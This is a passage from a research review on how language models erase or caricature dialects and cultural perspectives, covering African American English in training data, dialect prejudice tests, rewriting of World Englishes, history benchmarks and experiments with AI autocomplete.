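In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public training corpora for African American English (AAE), using software that estimates a text's dialect from its words. In general web corpora, the share of documents that were mainly AAE ranged from 0.007 per cent (RedPajama) to 0.18 per cent (RedPajama-v2). In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, it was 0.0009 per cent, or about one document in 110,000.

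Even these shares may be too high. Three native speakers of AAE checked a sample from C4, a widely used web corpus, and found no AAE features in more than half of the documents the software had flagged. Many were lists of search terms or of rappers' names. But the main count leaves out AAE inside mostly standard documents, such as quotations in a news story.

The annotators thought 51 per cent of the C4 texts that contained AAE features were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to have been written by a person, and others were companies' social media posts or forum posts that exaggerated the dialect. About 12 per cent of the documents flagged as AAE overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics, which are real AAE, but few people talk that way to a shop assistant or a chatbot. The annotators also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes,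 but they agreed with one another no more than chance would predict, so this figure is weak.

Filtering removes some of the little AAE available. The makers of C4 dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. Based on counts by Deas and colleagues, this removed about 8 per cent of all documents but 37 per cent of those flagged as AAE. The researchers also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity or quality, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than the English associated with white Americans. Most of the filters favoured transcripts of natural AAE conversation over tweets and lyrics. But such transcripts are scarce online, so the choice of sources probably matters more than the filters.

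A model that learned AAE from lyrics, adverts and machine-made pages could easily reproduce its slang and spellings but often get its grammar wrong. The results of the imitation tests fit this explanation, but none of these studies trained two models on corpora that differed only in their AAE, so the link remains an inference. Post-training may add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that reward models, which stand in for human raters during post-training, tended to score AAE texts lower and to steer conversations towards mainstream English.

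### What models associate with dialect speakers

In the 1960s psychologists developed the matched-guise test to measure attitudes that people would not admit to. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. If the content is the same, any difference in the judgements must come from the way of speaking.

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the test to language models. They used pairs of texts such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the same sentence with "I am". They put each version into a prompt that asked, without mentioning race, what a person who says this is like, and measured the probability the model gave to adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent". If "lazy" has a probability of 0.4 per cent after the AAE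 version and 0.2 per cent after the standard one, the model associates it more with AAE.

Across 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the adjectives most closely tied to AAE were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans that psychologists had recorded since 1933. GPT-4's top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked it about African Americans directly, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The models also gave AAE speakers less prestigious jobs and, in imaginary murder trials, sentenced them to death more often. Training on human ratings had improved the models' explicit statements about race but not their associations with the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against departures from standard English could explain the results, and concluded that it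 could not.

Later tests have found the same prejudice, but not always a gap between how models describe a racial group and what they associate with its dialect. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), the models' associations with African Americans were unfavourable even when the prompt named the group. For *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, each with a dialect version and a standard version, from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models were given one tweet at a time, most differences were small to moderate, and the standard version's advantage on "articulation" was among the largest. When they were given both versions together, as they might be in software that ranks job applicants, the differences grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek. Training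 Llama to give both versions the same scores narrowed the gap on some traits and widened it on others.

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) extended the test to Nigeria. They put 260 tweets into four varieties and measured how likely ten open models were to apply certain adjectives to the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with the Standard American version, negative adjectives were on average about 17 per cent more likely after AAE and 13 per cent more likely after Nigerian Pidgin, but 15 per cent less likely after Nigerian Standard English. Both Nigerian varieties are from the same country, so the models must be responding at least partly to the prestige of the variety.

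These effects are small, only modestly larger than the effects of changing trivial details such as a person's favourite colour. For Pidgin, some opposites became more likely together, such as "loud" and "quiet", which rose by nearly the same amount. This looks more like a general disturbance from text that the models predict poorly than like a stereotype. The AAE results are more consistent, and all ten models made negative adjectives more likely for AAE-speaking roommates. A language model also produced the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers checked them.

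Prejudice of this kind gives people a reason to avoid a dialect if they think software will grade their essay or screen their job application, but it does not by itself remove the dialect from the record. Neither of the two 2026 studies included that year's leading commercial models.

### When a model rewrites the user's own text

Models also favour standard English when they continue a text in AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a test of six open models on more than 17,000 tweets in AAE, each paired with a standard version. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The preference for the standard version was strongest with negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". Some of this may be a preference for tidy text, because people wrote the tweets and Gemini wrote the standard versions.

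The study also tested a remedy called activation steering. The researchers calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between AAE and standard versions of the same text, then added that difference to the model's activity while it ran. This moved the models towards matching the user's dialect about twice as much as the next best method did.

*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) is the most detailed study of rewriting and covers World Englishes. It uses the term "cultural ghosting" for edits that keep a text's meaning but remove its cultural markers. Its dataset contains 1,490 emails, social media posts and news texts: 601 in Indian English, 261 in Singaporean English, 89 in Nigerian English and 539 in American English for comparison. The study also lists 108 markers of three types. Lexical markers are words such as "prepone" (to move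 something to an earlier time). Pragmatic markers, such as "kindly" or the Singaporean particle "lah", convey politeness or social position. Syntactic markers are constructions such as "discuss about".

Five small open models (Mistral, Apertus, DeepHat, MiMo and Qwen3, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters) then rewrote every text three times. The baseline prompt asked for a "more professional" and grammatically correct text. A neutral prompt asked for better clarity and grammar, and a preservation prompt asked for the same but told the model to keep the cultural voice and regional expressions. With 1,490 texts, five models and three prompts, this made 22,350 outputs. The researchers scored each one with a simple formula:

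erasure rate = (markers in the original − markers in the output) / markers in the original

"Kindly do the needful and revert back" contains three markers: "kindly", "do the needful" and "revert back". If the model writes "Please take the necessary action and revert back", it has removed two of the three, so the rate is 67 per cent. If it writes "Please complete the task and respond promptly", it has removed all three and the rate is 100 per cent. A separate score, based on embeddings, measures how much of the meaning the rewrite keeps.

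The paper gives two very different erasure rates. The average per output was 10.26 per cent across all prompts, but under the baseline prompt the models erased 53.1 per cent of markers (1,657 of 3,120, counting each of the 624 markers once for each of the five models). The prompt explains very little of the gap, because the average per output under the baseline prompt was 11.56 per cent.

The first figure weights every text equally, while the second weights every marker equally. Suppose nine emails contain one marker each and a tenth contains ten, and the model erases all ten markers from the tenth email but none from the others. The average erasure rate per email is 10 per cent, but the model has erased 10 of the 19 markers, or 53 per cent. The real gap could arise this way if the models erased markers mainly from texts with many of them.

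A simpler explanation is that the average counted texts without markers as zeros, but Navneet and colleagues say that they selected only texts with a marker and left marker-free texts out of the average. Yet they report averages over all 1,490 texts per model, and at least 866 of those had no marker, because there were only 624 markers. If the markers were concentrated in about 320 texts, an erasure rate of 53 per cent in those texts would produce an average of about 11.5 per cent across all 1,490. The paper doesn't say how many texts contained markers, so a reader cannot tell which explanation is right. (The mean of its averages for the three prompts is also 9.70 per cent, not 10.26.) The 53.1 per cent figure is more relevant for someone who wants to know whether "do the needful" will survive an edit.

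The same count of markers gives the rates by type:

| Marker type | Markers × five models | Erased | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 990 | 708 | 71.5% |
| Syntactic | 830 | 467 | 56.3% |
| Lexical | 1,300 | 482 | 37.1% |

Navneet and colleagues had predicted this order. A model that preserves the meaning of a text should be more likely to keep "prepone", because it means moving the meeting to an earlier time. "Kindly" adds only respect, and "please" seems a fair substitute.

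The preservation prompt reduced the average erasure rate from 11.56 to 8.21 per cent, a relative fall of 29 per cent, with no loss of meaning. But the neutral prompt, which did not ask for a professional text, achieved about two thirds of that improvement, reducing the rate to 9.34 per cent. The preservation prompt also made "false preservation" more common, in which a marker stays but loses its function. In one example, an edit keeps "kindly" but turns a junior employee's respectful request into a merely polite one. Such cases, which the formula counts as successes, rose from 8 to 23 per cent in Mistral's outputs.

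Stronger methods did better in small trials. Navneet and colleagues got a 47 per cent reduction on 200 texts by forcing the model to copy the markers, and a 31 per cent reduction by generating five versions of each text and choosing the one that best combined meaning and markers.

No speakers of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English judged the study's rewritten texts, so the judgement that a "kindly" has lost its function is the researchers' own. A language model did part of the checking. Some of the texts came from the Enron and Clinton email archives, where "kindly" is not necessarily a feature of Indian English. Qwen3 had the lowest erasure rate (3.5 per cent) but also kept the least meaning, while Mistral had the highest (20.5 per cent) and kept the most. A low erasure rate therefore does not always indicate a careful edit. The study included no leading commercial models, and the researchers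 only suppose that those behave similarly.

### Whether users get what they asked for

Removing dialect from an email is reasonable when the user has asked for a more professional version. A reader in Chicago may not understand "do the needful", and an applicant from Lagos may prefer to sound like the other people the employer hires. The matched-guise results even suggest that this is prudent if software reads the applications. Keeping the dialect against the user's wishes would be patronising.

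But the request for professional English explains only part of the erasure. Under the neutral prompt, which made no such request, the models still erased about four fifths as much as under the baseline prompt. The models that continued AAE tweets in standard English were not told to standardise anything either. What counts as professional also varies between workplaces. In many Indian offices, "Respected sir" is the professional way to begin a letter to a superior, so a model that changes it to "Hello" makes the letter less suitable for its reader.

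The objection also applies only to individual users. Each writer may have a good reason to accept the standard version, but the written record will still lose cultural markers if enough of them do. Finding out how many writers accept such changes takes experiments with people, such as those with Indian writers who use autocomplete. Navneet and colleagues want assistants to keep cultural markers by default and offer a "keep my phrasing" option. It would probably help more if the assistant asked who will read the text, because "kindly" can suit a head office in Mumbai but not a bank in London.

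## Tests of what models say about history and places

A chatbot can write in a reader's dialect and still give a poor account of her country. Researchers have tested how often this happens by asking models about cities, ancient societies, wars and disputed inventions. The answers go wrong in four ways: a model may lack a fact, invent one, give only one side's version of events or refuse to answer. The best models of 2026 lack far fewer facts than those of 2024, and models now rarely refuse researchers' historical questions. One-sided emphasis has been harder to reduce because much of it comes from the sources models draw on.

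### How the record becomes one-sided

In September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals and contaminated the surrounding villages. The Soviet authorities evacuated people but kept the disaster secret for decades. As Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, officials said nothing or spoke of a small industrial accident, and dismissed reports of radiation as rumours or foreign lies. Even a complete digital archive of Soviet newspapers from that autumn would contain no honest account of the explosion.

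States also add to the written record. Russia honours Alexander Popov as the inventor of the radio with an annual Radio Day, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces Popov's status to a Soviet campaign. Such campaigns leave behind schoolbooks, speeches and newspaper articles, which can later become training data.

Gaps in the historical record often arise without censorship. Colonial administrations wrote reports and kept archives, while many of the people they ruled passed on their history by word of mouth. Libraries and companies have digitised only part of what survives on paper, and wealthy countries have digitised more than poor ones. Scholars also know more about the Global North than the Global South, and more about recent periods than ancient ones, as Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large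 Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*. They built their test on Seshat, a databank of past societies whose creators set out to cover every world region but drew mostly on English-language publications.

National traditions of history often coexist on the web with little exchange between them. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) examined Wikipedia articles on the Battle of Posada, fought in 1330 between Hungary and Wallachia, a principality in what is now Romania. The Romanian, Hungarian and English editions contained 119 citations, and only two sources appeared in more than one edition. A language model judged which side each citation supported, and human annotators mostly agreed with it when they checked a large sample. In the Romanian article, 91.1 per cent of citations supported the Romanian version and 2.2 per cent the Hungarian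 one. In the Hungarian article, the shares were 23.1 and 25.0 per cent respectively.

These percentages imply only about 45 Romanian and 52 Hungarian citations, all on one battle, so they are weak evidence about Wikipedia in general. Romanian editors also have an innocent reason to cite books in Romanian. But the case illustrates how an article can be neutral in tone and still take nearly all its evidence from one country's historians. Omissions can also last for years. Creanga and colleagues compared versions of the articles on Bessarabia, which the Soviet Union took from Romania in 1940, and found that the Russian edition hardly mentioned Soviet deportations until 2024.

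### What training adds

English often makes up at least 90 per cent of the training data that developers have released or described, according to Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. A model therefore learns about many countries mainly from what people have written about them in English. Training and sampling then favour the most frequent account, so an account found in only a minority of sources can disappear from the model's answers.

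Developers can try to correct such imbalances, but Biderman and colleagues argue that these corrections often leave the underlying bias in place. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model itself had not changed. Such corrections can also falsify history. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported that Google's Gemini had produced images of ethnically diverse Nazi soldiers. Google had probably tuned the system to show diverse groups of people without making exceptions for historical settings where this would be inaccurate.

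### Descriptions of cities and advice to travellers

Qadri and colleagues looked for cultural erasure in what two Google models wrote about the world's cities. To study simplification, they gave the model PaLM five requests, such as "Can you describe Lagos?", for each of 50 cities and collected ten answers to each request, or 2,500 descriptions in all. Three annotators marked the themes in each description, and the researchers counted a theme as present if at least two annotators had marked it.

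Annotators found mentions of the economy in 20.0 per cent of the descriptions of African cities, a higher share than for any other continent. They found mentions of culture in 21.4 per cent, significantly less often than for Europe, North America or Latin America. Nine of the ten cities that scored lowest on culture were in Africa or Asia, and eight of the ten that scored highest were in what Qadri and colleagues call the western world. The researchers see the same pattern in Western media, which have long presented Europe as a place of art and Africa as a place of economic need or promise.

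Culture was still slightly more common than the economy in the African descriptions, but one of the five requests asked for "a few paragraphs about the culture" of the city. If PaLM had always complied, that request alone would have brought culture's share to 20 per cent. Either the model often failed to follow the request or it hardly ever mentioned African culture unprompted. A larger weakness is that the study had no human-written descriptions for comparison. Lagos is a commercial centre, and a good encyclopaedia would mention that. The study therefore shows a difference between continents, but not whether PaLM exaggerated or merely reproduced it.

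To study omission, the researchers asked PaLM 2 for travel advice, using prompts of the form "I like art. Which city should I visit?" The prompts covered seven interests, including museums, history and a spiritual journey. The researchers tried each prompt in four settings, including a general chatbot and an educational tutor, and collected ten answers per setting, 280 in all. An answer could name several cities, so the shares below add up to more than 100 per cent.

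| Region | Answers that named a city there | Most frequent city, as a share of the region's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe | 48.9% | Rome, 39% |
| Western Europe | 41.1% | Paris, 94% |
| Eastern Asia | 40.7% | Tokyo, 49% |
| Northern Europe | 27.9% | London, 100% |
| North America | 21.8% | New York, 67% |
| Southern Asia | 8.9% | Varanasi, 68% |
| Southern Africa | 4.3% | Cape Town, 100% |
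| Northern Africa | 2.9% | Marrakech, 60% |

PaLM 2 never named a city in Western, Eastern or Central Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean, Polynesia, Melanesia or Micronesia. Southern Asia came up mainly for travellers who wanted a spiritual journey, and Eastern Europe only for those who liked architecture.

Travel advice is an awkward test of erasure because any recommendation leaves out nearly every city on earth. Under Liu and colleagues' proposed definition, a critic has to state what a better answer would have been. Qadri and colleagues note that London and Paris each hold less than a tenth of their region's population, but population is a poor standard for travel advice. Someone who likes museums has good reasons to visit London regardless of how many people live there.

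For other interests, such as history, better answers could reasonably include Timbuktu, Lalibela or Samarkand at least occasionally. All three lie in regions that the model never mentioned, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If the model named a West African city in 2 per cent of its answers on average, the probability of finding none in 280 would be at most 0.98²⁸⁰, or about 0.35 per cent. The absence of any city from most of sub-Saharan Africa across 280 answers supports the charge of erasure, although a single answer of "Paris" would not. The requests also did not indicate where the traveller lived, which a useful adviser would want to know before recommending London to someone in Accra. Google replaced both models long ago.

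### Missing knowledge

Hauser and colleagues tested factual knowledge directly, with multiple-choice questions made from part of Seshat. That part contains 36,000 data points about more than 600 past societies, mostly from between the Neolithic and the Industrial Revolution. A typical question is whether a society had writing in a certain period, with the possible answers "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent". The inferred answers apply where historians have only indirect evidence.

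A model that always answered "present" would be right on 47 per cent of the questions, so the researchers calculated accuracy separately for each of the four answers and took the average. By this measure, that model scores 25 per cent, the same as random guessing. In August 2024, GPT-4-Turbo scored highest of seven models, at 46.0 per cent.

The gaps between regions were smaller than the unevenness of the record might suggest. GPT-4-Turbo scored higher on Latin America (49.2 per cent) than on Europe (44.4), sub-Saharan Africa (42.6) or Oceania (38.0). It also scored higher on the period from 8000 to 6000 BCE (55.3 per cent) than on the years after 1500 (38.7). Hauser and colleagues suspect that models struggle with the complexity of recent history. The questions about early farming villages may also be easier, since it takes little expertise to guess that a village had no law courts. The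 correct answers come mostly from scholarship in English, so a model trained on the work of a region's own historians would not necessarily score higher.

In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compared five history benchmarks and found that scores fell sharply as questions moved from Western to global history and from multiple choice to open answers. He concluded that the models of the time could not reason historically. In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise report that 18 models struggled with complex research questions based on the Chinese imperial examinations.

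Newer results are much better, at least at school level. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the Polish school-leaving examination in history, which requires short written answers and an essay. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2 per cent, while the average pupil scored 44.1 per cent. These two models did almost equally well on Polish and world history. The other six scored between 2.3 and 10.8 points lower on Polish history than on world history. Grok 4, for example, scored 97.6 per cent on world history and 91.7 per cent on Polish history.

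The papers could have been in the models' training data, because the questions and official answers are online. But memorised answers would not explain why questions about twentieth-century Polish culture and politics were the hardest. One question required picking the oldest of three documents. Most models identified the documents but could not put them in order.

Poland has a large publishing industry and a big Wikipedia edition, so its case may not apply to Oceania or sub-Saharan Africa. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) lists the Seshat test among the main history benchmarks and notes that nobody had systematically compared reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, with other models on such tasks. So it is unclear whether the gaps of 2024 have closed for the least documented regions.

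### Invented detail

Missing knowledge does more harm when a model answers anyway. Ortu and colleagues asked for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. One model invented a dam burst on 24 August that swept away villages and killed hundreds. A visitor who had never heard of the real accident, at Kyshtym, would have no reason to doubt the label, and Soviet secrecy is one reason so few people have heard of it.

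The best-known fabrications by AI systems concern the Holocaust. *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a report commissioned by UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, warns that AI systems may invent facts, help people forge evidence, repeat hate speech after extremists manipulate them, spread Holocaust denial found in their data, and reduce a complex history to its most famous episodes. According to the report, Google's chatbot Bard sometimes made up eyewitness testimony when users asked about lesser-known massacres. The Mail & Guardian reported that UNESCO also found ChatGPT had invented a "Holocaust by drowning".

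Historians have recorded the Holocaust more thoroughly than almost any other crime, but a model's training data mentions Auschwitz many thousands of times and a shooting in a Ukrainian village perhaps once or never. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026), an audit of AI answers about wartime atrocities in Ukraine, found that answers were usually most accurate on general questions about the Holocaust and less accurate on particular episodes, especially obscure ones. Across all question types, at best about half of the answers agreed with the researchers' human baseline. One of the systems was Bing Chat, a name Microsoft dropped in 2023, so the answers are much older than the paper.

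Models can also invent history when they role-play. The app Historical Figures let users chat with prominent Nazis. Its version of Joseph Goebbels claimed that he had tried to prevent violence against Jews, according to *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory*, an announcement by the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance. Teachers may use role play too, for instance by asking a model to answer like an Indian historian of the 1920s. *Chronologic* (2026) introduces a test of how accurately models do this, and warns that students have no easy way to tell a faithful answer from a caricature.

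None of the newer studies repeats UNESCO's prompts, so the evidence that current models invent less is indirect. Models that score 96 per cent in a written examination cannot be inventing much, at least on the topics that schools teach. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) also reports almost perfect agreement across languages and models on a statement about the Holocaust in Romania.

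### Softened accounts

An answer can mislead without containing anything false. Ortu and colleagues collected 500 contested events from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries and wrote two short accounts of each, one based on mainstream scholarship and one on a distortion that a government or movement had promoted. Five medium-sized models then wrote about each event in eleven formats, such as a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post. Three other models judged whether each text was closer to the scholarly account or the distorted one.

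Between 10.6 per cent (Grok-3-mini) and 31.6 per cent (Mistral 7B) of the texts failed the initial check, and the judges sorted these by type of fault. For GPT-4.1-mini, 11.5 per cent failed. The judges classed 54.5 per cent of those as softened, 28.5 per cent as falsely balanced between the two accounts, 16.2 per cent as mostly right and 0.8 per cent as endorsing the distortion. Roughly six in every hundred of all the model's texts therefore softened the event, and fewer than one in a thousand endorsed a false version. Ortu and colleagues give the example of a genocide described as "population displacement during conflict".

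Short and ceremonial formats produced the most such texts, while fact checks and textbook passages produced the fewest. Failures were fairly uncommon for events in Germany (11.4 per cent) and Russia (12.2 per cent), whose dictatorships historians have studied closely, and more common for Estonia and Croatia (over 35 per cent). But many countries had only a handful of events, and Iran's rate, the highest, came from a single event. No professional historian took part, so the researchers' own summaries determined what counted as softening. For 30 texts, the researchers compared the models' verdicts with those of five people, and the majority verdicts of the two groups agreed 86 per cent of the time.

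### The same dispute in different languages

Guey and colleagues tested whether the language of a question changes whose claim appears in the answer. In June 2026, they asked eleven models in twelve languages about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. Some questions were open ("Who invented the radio?"), while others named two candidates. The researchers coded 75,896 answers.

The radio is the clearest example. If 100 people ask in Russian, about 85 of them will see Popov's name. If 100 people ask in other languages, only about 48 will. Almost everyone will see Marconi's name, whatever the language. Most of the other disputes follow the same pattern:

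| Claimant | Dispute | Named when asked in the claimant's language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov | Radio | 85% (Russian) | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Printing | 98% (Chinese) | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | 81% (Portuguese) | 66% |
| Choe Yun-ui | Printing | 71% (Korean) | 59% |
| The Wright brothers | Aeroplane | 99% (English) | 98% |
| Newton | Calculus | 100% (English) | 100% |

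In a statistical model that controlled for answer length, fame and other factors, the odds of naming a claimant were 1.8 times as high when the question was in the language associated with that claimant. For open questions alone, the odds were three times as high. The length of the claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question did not account for the effect. Nobody has measured the rest of the training text, so the obvious explanation, that each language's texts favour its own heroes, has not been fully tested.

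Guey and colleagues acknowledge that an answer mentioning Popov may serve a Russian speaker well, but they object that the user isn't told that the answer depends on the language. The result also counts against a simple account of homogenisation, because the models retain national versions of the past. However, these versions are easiest to find by asking in the national language. A Brazilian pupil who switches to English because chatbots work better in it is less likely to read about Santos-Dumont.

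Models contradict themselves more sharply on territorial disputes. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) was an early test, with questions about 251 disputed territories in the claimants' languages. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues asked models which side was justified in disputes such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Aegean islands. GPT-4o-mini supported Greece when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish. Across seven disputes between countries with different languages, models reversed their position in 36.7 per cent of cases, which would be 18 of 49 pairs of model and dispute.

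Those questions encouraged partisan answers because they asked the model to choose between two countries. In the study by Guey and colleagues, where models could write freely, only 4.6 per cent of answers named a single inventor and ignored the rivals. The share was 23.6 per cent for insulin, where the Canadian Frederick Banting is much better known than the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu. Naming a rival in the question reduced the share of answers that ignored all rivals, from 11.2 per cent for open questions to 3.1 per cent for questions with two names.

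Models do not always favour the country whose language the user writes in. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) reports that GPT-4o assigned the Spratly Islands to China when the question was in Chinese, and to Vietnam when it was in Vietnamese, English, Malay or Tagalog, although Malaysia and the Philippines also claim some of the islands. When GPT-4o was given documents in English, its answer to the Chinese question changed to Vietnam, even though most of the documents took no side. On Romanian history, answers in Hungarian differed from the consensus mainly on the population of Transylvania, which Hungary once ruled.

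The developer's country can matter as much as the user's language. Alali and colleagues asked nine models about five issues involving China: its treatment of minorities, Xinjiang, Tibet, the South China Sea and artificial islands. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, supported the Chinese government's position on all five when asked directly. The others mostly opposed it, though Mistral and Gemini also accepted Chinese rule in Tibet. DeepSeek called allegations of abuse in Xinjiang unfounded, but its position changed under two of the four other ways of asking. With only one Chinese model, the study can't separate the effects of Chinese training text from those of deliberate post-training or legal requirements.

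### Refusal

Refusing to cover a subject can erase it as thoroughly as omitting it, and crude filters cause some refusals. Makhortykh reports that OpenAI's image generator had a filter for the word "Holocaust", but users could get round it and receive misleading images by asking for a picture of atrocities against Jews in the twentieth century. The filter therefore hindered a teacher who used the correct term more than someone who wanted to evade the filter.

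Guey and colleagues found almost no refusals in the text answers they coded, and the models that Alali and colleagues tested almost always took a side. OpenAI's o3-mini stayed neutral on Kashmir when asked directly, but took a position each time the question was asked another way. No study has tracked how often successive models refuse historical questions, so it is hard to say how much refusals have fallen.

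Models may now refuse too little. When Ortu and colleagues explicitly requested the distorted version of an event, for example in a post defending a country against "false accusations", between 80.7 and 96.9 per cent of the texts departed from the scholarly account. Models can also agree in subtler ways. On essay topics in the Polish examination that called for an argument against the given thesis, GPT-5.4 failed to argue against it in two thirds of its attempts. Essays on the wrong side lost almost no marks for it, averaging 14.68 points out of 15, compared with 14.69 for the others.

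### Models compared with what they replace

A pupil who doesn't ask a chatbot will probably read a textbook or the first search result, and either may be more one-sided. More than 95 per cent of the models' answers about inventions acknowledged a rival or a dispute, while many schoolbooks name only one inventor. A Romanian reader of the Wikipedia article on Posada would find little evidence from the Hungarian side.

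Creanga and colleagues came closest to testing this reply. They extracted conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles about Vlad the Impaler's night attack on the camp of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II in 1462. A model then summarised the claims under four instructions, and a second model instance scored the summaries for neutrality from 0 to 1. Summaries produced by a plain request scored 0.47, because the model often settled the dispute in favour of one side. Summaries scored 0.97 when the model was told to write as a peer-reviewed historian, and 1.00 when it was told to preserve the disagreement and attribute each claim.

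A model that has both sets of claims and a suitable instruction can therefore give both sides in one text, which the national articles may not do. The perfect score is less impressive than it seems, because the scoring rewarded exactly what the instruction demanded. The researchers did not score the Wikipedia articles for neutrality in the same way, so the experiment does not show whether even the plain summary was fairer than the articles.

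None of these studies compared a chatbot's answers with several countries' textbooks on the same question. The closest comparison is by Wright and colleagues, who found that web search results contained a wider range of claims than any model's answers. A comparison with textbooks would need to cover more than how balanced each text is. Romanian and Hungarian schoolbooks may both be partisan, but in different directions, so both versions remain in print. If pupils in both countries used one even-handed chatbot, they might learn more about the other side, but details that only one country's historians had thought worth recording could disappear from both classrooms.

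## Experiments in which people write with AI suggestions

The tests described so far measure what models produce. They don't show how people write with a model, since people may ignore or rewrite its suggestions. Comparing the texts of AI users with other people's wouldn't isolate the tool's effect, because the two groups may have written differently to begin with. Someone who is unsure of her English, for example, might use an assistant more and also prefer stock phrases. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the tool. With enough participants, the groups are then alike on average in fluency, age and taste, so any sizeable difference between their texts must come from the tool.

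### Indian and American writers with autocomplete

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, report the experiment that comes closest to testing the concern about erasure. Through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, they recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had lived in the same country all their lives. Everyone wrote four texts in English, each at least 50 words long. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with autocomplete. When these participants paused, GPT-4o's suggestion of up to ten words appeared in grey after the cursor, and they could press Tab to accept it. The other 53 participants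 wrote unaided.

The researchers told GPT-4o the topic but not the writer's country. Its first suggestion to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. Participants accepted only about one suggestion in eight, but accepted text made up 53 per cent of the average Indian essay and 42 per cent of the average American one. The suggestions also cut the time per text from 278 seconds to about 180 for Indians and from 232 to 161 for Americans.

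Agarwal and colleagues then used embeddings to compare every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic. On a scale where 1 is identical in meaning, the average similarity was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. The table gives the size of this and related changes as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The last column converts d into the chance that a random pair of essays involving AI is more alike than a random pair without it, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. This chance would be 50 per cent if the tool had no effect.

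| Essays compared | Who used AI | Cohen's d | Chance that the AI pair is more alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian with Indian | Both | 0.26 | 57% |
| American with American | Both | 0.33 | 59% |
| Indian with American | Both | 0.44 | 62% |
| Indian with American | Only the Indian | 0.22 | 56% |
| Indian with American | Only the American | 0.12 | 53% |

All five increases are statistically significant, but several are small. The tests treat every pair of essays as independent, although the 2,784 Indian–American pairs of essays written without AI come from only 53 people. The results are therefore less certain than the significance levels imply.

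A similarity score doesn't show which group moved towards the other, so the researchers made the last two comparisons. With AI, the Indians' essays moved 0.22 towards the Americans' unaided writing, while the Americans' essays moved 0.12 towards the Indians' unaided writing. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that AI pulls Indian writing towards Western styles more than it pulls American writing towards Indian ones. Both groups may also have moved towards GPT-4o's own style, which is closer to American writing. The Indians accepted more of its text, which would widen the gap between the two figures. The researchers don't report testing whether that gap could be due to chance.

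The researchers also trained a simple classifier to guess a writer's country from an essay's embedding. It was right for 90.6 per cent of the unaided essays and 83.5 per cent of those written with AI. On emails requesting leave, accuracy fell further, from 82.9 per cent without AI to 60 per cent with it. Such emails name few dishes or festivals, so Indian writers mentioning fewer Indian ones probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55 per cent of the emails written with AI, so the classifier could barely tell the two groups apart. However, the 60 per cent figure is imprecise because there were only 65 of these emails.

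The assistant is unlikely to have caused the convergence merely by correcting mistakes that Indian writers make more often. The researchers ran a grammar checker with more than 6,000 rules on all the essays, with its spell-checker off because it flagged Indian names. Errors fell by a similar amount in both groups, and only the Americans' drop was statistically significant. Vocabulary changed more clearly. The Indians repeated words more than the Americans did when writing without AI, but with AI their vocabulary became more varied and the difference disappeared.

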